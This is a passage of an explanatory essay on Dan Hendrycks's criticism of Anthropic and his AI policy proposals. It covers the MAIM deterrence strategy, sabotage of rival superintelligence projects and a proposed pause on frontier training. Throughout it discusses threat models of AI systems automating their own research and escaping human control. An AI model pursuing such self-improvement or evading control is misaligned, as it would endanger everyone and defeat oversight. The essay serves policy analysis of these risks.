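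Hendrycks ended his advisory work on 18 November 2026, the day the statement against Anthropic appeared. If he had stayed on, critics could have said he was attacking his clients' competitor. The signatories still include one person with a link to a rival, Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI but now runs another company. An earlier exchange between him and Hendrycks had led to the advisory job.

### The campaign against Anthropic

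Hendrycks already had doubts about Anthropic in 2023. He told Docker that its niche was being "the safest of the racing companies", which could help it win defence contracts. He said this position might also give it a reason to keep safety discoveries to itself, since publishing them would help competitors. In the same interview he complained about "safety washing", such as a responsible scaling policy that satisfies regulators while committing a company to almost nothing. Anthropic had published a policy with that name two months earlier.

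Hendrycks broadened his criticism in September 2026. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) argued that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, so if computers could one day hold far more happy minds than there will ever be humans, a strict utilitarian might see human extinction as a risk worth taking. He had touched on this attitude in 2023, when he mocked people at AI companies who justify their work by calling themselves "risk neutral".

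*The MisAnthropic Statement* followed on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but is racing to build it first, and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three more specific charges from CAIS:

- Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.
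- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its scaling policy in February 2026.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has described its role in the statement in different ways. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it "joined" a coalition in signing. But in the CAIS newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that CAIS had led the statement. By then it had more than 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. Constantin reports that on the DealBook panel the same day, Hendrycks also accused Anthropic of having no safety plan.

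Anthropic's leaders have long defended their approach by saying they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, rejects this defence. Writing as So8res (2026), he argues in the post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence also has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

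Anthropic has taken some steps in that direction. In September, its chief executive called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, 2026). On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause is a commercial sacrifice, which counts against the charge that safety is only a brand. But a company that pauses releases can still train new models and use them to do AI research, which is where the danger of self-improvement lies.

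The blogger Scott Alexander had already defended the companies' sincerity in October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He pointed out that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 10% or higher. Alexander's argument responds well to people who think the warnings are marketing, but it does little to address Hendrycks's complaint that Anthropic believes the warnings and builds the technology anyway.

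Another critic, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that current AI can do, such as through ordinary chatbot errors (quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

### Do motives matter?

Hendrycks's focus on one company's beliefs is hard to reconcile with what he told Docker in 2023, that intentions do not particularly matter under intense competition. He said companies start out caring about safety, but the race forces them to put speed first. Benton still holds that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and he says Anthropic has avoided a really severe incident partly by luck.

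Most of the charges against Anthropic fit the 2023 theory. A company that drops its promise to pause while its rivals keep going is behaving as Hendrycks predicted. He also said in 2023 that safety-minded companies compete harder, and find it easier to justify racing, when they think a rival is reckless. A company's good opinion of itself can therefore make the race worse. And if a reputation for safety reassures regulators and attracts talented staff, damaging that reputation changes the incentives as well as public opinion.

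Hendrycks's argument about utilitarians fits less well with his earlier theory that competition explains what companies do. If that theory is right, a company run by people with no interest in blissful AIs would race too. To show that utilitarianism matters, he would need examples of utilitarians taking risks that their competitors refused to take. Without such examples, his earlier theory implies that another company would take Anthropic's place in the race and face the same pressures.

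## What does he want governments to do?

Hendrycks has held since 2023 that competition largely decides how AI companies behave, so governments have to change the terms on which the companies compete. In March 2025 he told the Lawfare podcast that people who worry about AI should lobby governments rather than companies, which might at best spend 1% more of their budgets on safety. His proposals have become blunter. He began with liability law and international cooperation, then argued that states should deter one another from building superintelligence, and in November 2026 called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs.

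### Liability, treaties and a CERN for AI

In the November 2023 Future of Life Institute interview, Hendrycks suggested making cloud providers legally liable if they run unsafe or unverified AI systems for customers. Providers would then have a reason to check what runs on their machines instead of renting them to anyone who pays.

Liability makes companies pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people, but Hendrycks pointed out that no company could pay for the end of civilisation. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is at most $100 million, or 1% of that. When Docker asked about compulsory insurance, Hendrycks answered that insurers rely on spreading many separate losses, which is impossible when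 one disaster hits everyone at once.

He therefore also wanted to limit who can use dangerous capabilities. Medical researchers, for instance, could use models with advanced knowledge of biology while others used models without it. Docker worried that such limits might help governments become totalitarian. Hendrycks agreed there was a tension and said the most powerful systems should be under democratic control. He added that some precautions, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring waterways for pathogens, give the state little extra power.

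Hendrycks wanted the United States and China to cooperate before an arms race began. He also suggested clarifying antitrust law so that AI companies could agree to compete less, and creating an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. A broad coalition of countries would steer the laboratory, which would be at least partly separate from their armed forces. He argued that a dangerous system would be easier to shut down if doing so did not also disable an army, and that an organisation controlling both military force and most of the world's automated labour would have "basically all the power in the world". But governments are most likely to pay for such a laboratory if they think AI matters for security, in which case they will want their militaries involved.

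SB 1047, the California bill he helped draft, was much narrower. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue developers that broke the rules and caused serious harm. After the bill was vetoed, Hendrycks kept asking for modest domestic rules. In the Lawfare interview, he said companies should at least tell the US government whatever they already tell the European Union about their models' capabilities. Otherwise, he said, officials who learned of a big Chinese project would have no idea how far American companies had got.

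### The Superintelligence Strategy

By then he expected most of the reduction in risk to come from relations among the United States, China and Russia. *Superintelligence Strategy*, his March 2025 paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, has three parts: deterrence between powerful states, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other reckless groups, and competitiveness. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the paper came out when it did because new models trained to reason were improving quickly and China had nearly caught up with the United States.

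Nonproliferation relies mainly on controlling AI chips, much as governments restrict uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Each chip costs $30,000 or more, so Hendrycks thinks governments could track them. He expects the United States and China to cooperate on this, because neither wants terrorists to have an AI that can design a pathogen. Frazier asked whether China might let armed groups in the Middle East have advanced AI to draw the United States into a conflict. Hendrycks thought this unlikely, because a pathogen could evolve and threaten China too, and because it is hard to give a group some advanced capabilities without others. His answer works better for biology than for hacking, since hackers can choose their targets.

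Hendrycks's recommendations on competitiveness are largely about Taiwan. The supply chain for advanced AI chips is mostly in the United States and allied countries, but the chips themselves are made in Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion or blockade would remove America's main advantage. Hendrycks said that many forecasters put the chance of an invasion this decade at 20% or more. He wants the United States or its allies to make AI chips at home, and complained that much of the money from the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy law, had gone to Intel, which he said does not make serious AI chips.

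Robert Wright, who interviewed Hendrycks for the NonZero podcast, thinks American chip policy makes war over Taiwan more likely. He argues in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* that China had a reason to protect the Taiwanese factories when it could buy their best chips. US export restrictions, which Hendrycks and his co-authors support, have weakened that reason. If the United States then seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, China might want to destroy the factories. This is a serious problem for the strategy because it follows from the strategy's own logic. New factories elsewhere would eventually make Taiwan a less tempting target, but they take years to build, and China would have the most to gain by acting before they opened.

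### Why rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project

The paper's best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. The argument starts with an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research without people. Hendrycks asked Frazier to imagine a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. The company would have 50,000 times as much research labour, though progress would speed up by less because experiments also need computing power. Even a far smaller gain could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

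The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. If the state that builds superintelligence controls it, it could develop weapons that leave its rivals defenceless. It might find their nuclear submarines or build missile defences good enough to stop their retaliation.
2. If it loses control of the superintelligence, every country is in danger, including its allies.
3. Rivals therefore face a threat to their survival in either case, and have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
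4. They also have the means, because the project depends on huge data centres, poorly protected companies and a fragile supply of chips.
5. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

A rival's choice in the third step can be written as an inequality. Sabotage is worthwhile if

s × [c × D + (1 − c) × L] > K

where s is the chance that sabotage works and c is the chance that the builder keeps control. D is the rival's loss if the builder does keep control, L is its loss if the builder does not, and K is the cost of sabotage, including the risk of war. If either outcome would destroy the rival, D equals L and c drops out. A government that thinks superintelligence would be easy to control then has as much reason to act as one that thinks control is impossible.

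The argument needs D, the loss a rival fears, to be large, and D would be smaller for a rival that trusted the builder to use superintelligence peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises. K, the cost of sabotage, is a bigger problem, because if sabotage could lead to nuclear war, K might be as large as the loss that sabotage was meant to prevent.

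That is why Hendrycks prefers the mildest methods. States would start with spying and move on to cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. He told Frazier that missile strikes would be "pretty needless". In 2023, he had simply warned that a country briefly ahead in AI might be tempted to attack a rival before it could catch up, and so set off a global catastrophe. With MAIM, he accepts that AI will tempt states to attack first and tries to steer them towards smaller attacks.

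The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a policy. The prediction, as Delaney summarises it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that powerful countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence, with cyberattacks or even physical strikes. The policy is a set of steps to make that situation less dangerous. Someone could accept the prediction and still doubt that the steps would be enough.

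### Keeping sabotage from turning into war

Hendrycks wants data centres to be built far from cities. An attacker that disabled a remote power plant would stop the AI project without cutting off electricity to millions of people. He took the idea from nuclear planners who aimed missiles at military bases instead of cities. He also wants states to discuss which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate, and to let one another inspect data centres.

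Hendrycks does not want AI companies to try to keep out foreign intelligence services. He told Frazier that China could read almost everything at the leading American laboratories by exploiting an unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging software they use. Frazier hoped that someone had told Slack to improve its security, but Hendrycks disagreed. He said that making a company secure against a superpower would take years, drive away many of its staff and make the world less stable, because rivals would no longer know what the company was doing. He cited the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory.

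Weak security also makes models easier to steal, which conflicts with nonproliferation. Companies could try to use security that keeps out criminals but not states. But that would become harder if AI gave criminals the hacking skills of an intelligence service.

MAIM was also an alternative to a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project", named after the programme that built the atomic bomb. Under that proposal, the United States would increase its lead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks objected that the lead had become too small to rely on and that the attempt would be extremely provocative. He also argued that the project could not stay secret, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He wants countries to compete over robots, drones and chips instead,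 as the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after neither could hope for a nuclear monopoly.

Having a strategy seems to have made him somewhat more hopeful. He told Frazier that he now put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, down from 80% some years earlier, though he stressed that the figure was very uncertain and could change within months.

### Would deterrence work?

One question in the notes for Hendrycks's ChinaTalk interview is whether the United States and China can hope for a stable state on the way to human-level AI. Wright doubts that MAIM would provide one. Both sides know what counts as a nuclear attack under MAD, but under MAIM each would have to judge how threatening its own AI projects looked to the other. Wright thinks the United States has historically been very bad at this, and suspects that China already finds the chip restrictions more threatening than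 American officials realise.

Wildeford likewise says in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD depends on a clear red line, a nuclear attack, so each side knows when to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM has a red line too, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. No rival has knocked out the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified exactly what would trigger retaliation.

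That example shows that vague threats can work, but a blackout is obvious. A company may automate its research one task at a time, and a foreign government could easily misjudge when people had stopped directing it. Hendrycks's proposed inspections would help, but the suspected state would have to cooperate. David Abecassis, another critic, adds that the last stage might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary.

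A state might also hide its project or divide it among many sites. Frazier joked about putting a data centre inside a mountain. Hendrycks and Khoja say that leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that protecting a project in other ways would slow it down. Their argument is convincing while the best AI needs enormous data centres, but it would be weaker if researchers could build equally capable systems with far fewer chips.

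Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raise a harder problem. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well try. The money it would waste gives it some reason to stop. But if success were worth ten times what the project costs, trying would be worthwhile unless sabotage succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Repeated sabotage would slow the project and force the state to spend money on protection. If the state still refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. They doubt that a state expecting this response would continue. But one that did would face steadily harsher attacks, which is how the critics fear a war would start.

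Rehman and colleagues also worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Their reply is a good one if the alternative is an unrestrained race, since states will spy on and threaten one another anyway. It does not show that MAIM is safer than a treaty, or that states should treat attacks on data centres as normal. Hendrycks and Khoja want such attacks to become more accepted under international norms, which could make a mistaken one easier to justify.

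### From deterrence to a pause

In 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* rejected a moratorium on the grounds that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The same year, Hendrycks told Frazier that he did not expect companies to stop voluntarily.

That October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It included conditions for lifting the ban but no plan for enforcing it. A month earlier, Hendrycks and Khoja had written that wary rivals would not accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

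At the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Hendrycks went further and proposed an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. He would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and would spend the pause making them more reliable, fixing security weaknesses and helping to protect critical infrastructure.

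He said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so the country now needed "a more blunt intervention". He thought the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. The history of SB 1047 partly supports his complaint about companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but Elon Musk supported it, and after lawmakers amended it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

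Hendrycks also said the leading companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, because they make their money from coding. If so, a pause might delay fewer medical advances than its opponents fear. But general-purpose models can help medical researchers even if the company that made them has no healthcare team.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Enforcement would probably require much less surveillance than that at first. The largest training runs use vast numbers of expensive chips in a few places, so a government could monitor chip sales and data centres without watching ordinary computer users. Hendrycks and Khoja had already suggested checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

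Hodak's objection would become stronger over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. To keep the pause effective, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting more places, or restrict research into better methods. Either would intrude further on people's privacy and freedom, and an indefinite pause sets no date for this to end.

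The pause also wouldn't stop companies from running many copies of their existing models to do AI research, and they might make a lot of progress that way without exceeding the limit on training. A rule on the size of training runs is easier to enforce than one on automated research, but Hendrycks and Khoja said automated research most clearly deserved sabotage.

### Could a pause depend on MAIM?

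A US law could stop American companies but not Chinese ones. For the pause to work, China would have to accept it too, and each country would need a way to catch the other cheating. The threat of sabotage under MAIM could back such an agreement. In their 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja described deterrence as a path to cooperation, in which inspections and enforceable agreements would eventually replace spying and sabotage.

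Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed an international moratorium in 2023, with members willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, discusses his proposal alongside MAIM. Both ideas assume that governments can spot dangerous progress early enough to stop it.

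A pause would need a much earlier red line than MAIM. Under that 2025 strategy, China could train ever larger models as long as it did not seem close to automating AI research or gaining a decisive advantage. Under a pause, the first training run over the size limit would break the agreement. The threat of sabotage would also be less believable, because a run slightly over the limit would not endanger another country's survival, and few governments would risk war over it. A pause would therefore need milder penalties, such as cutting off the supply of chips, for small violations, with sabotage as a last resort.
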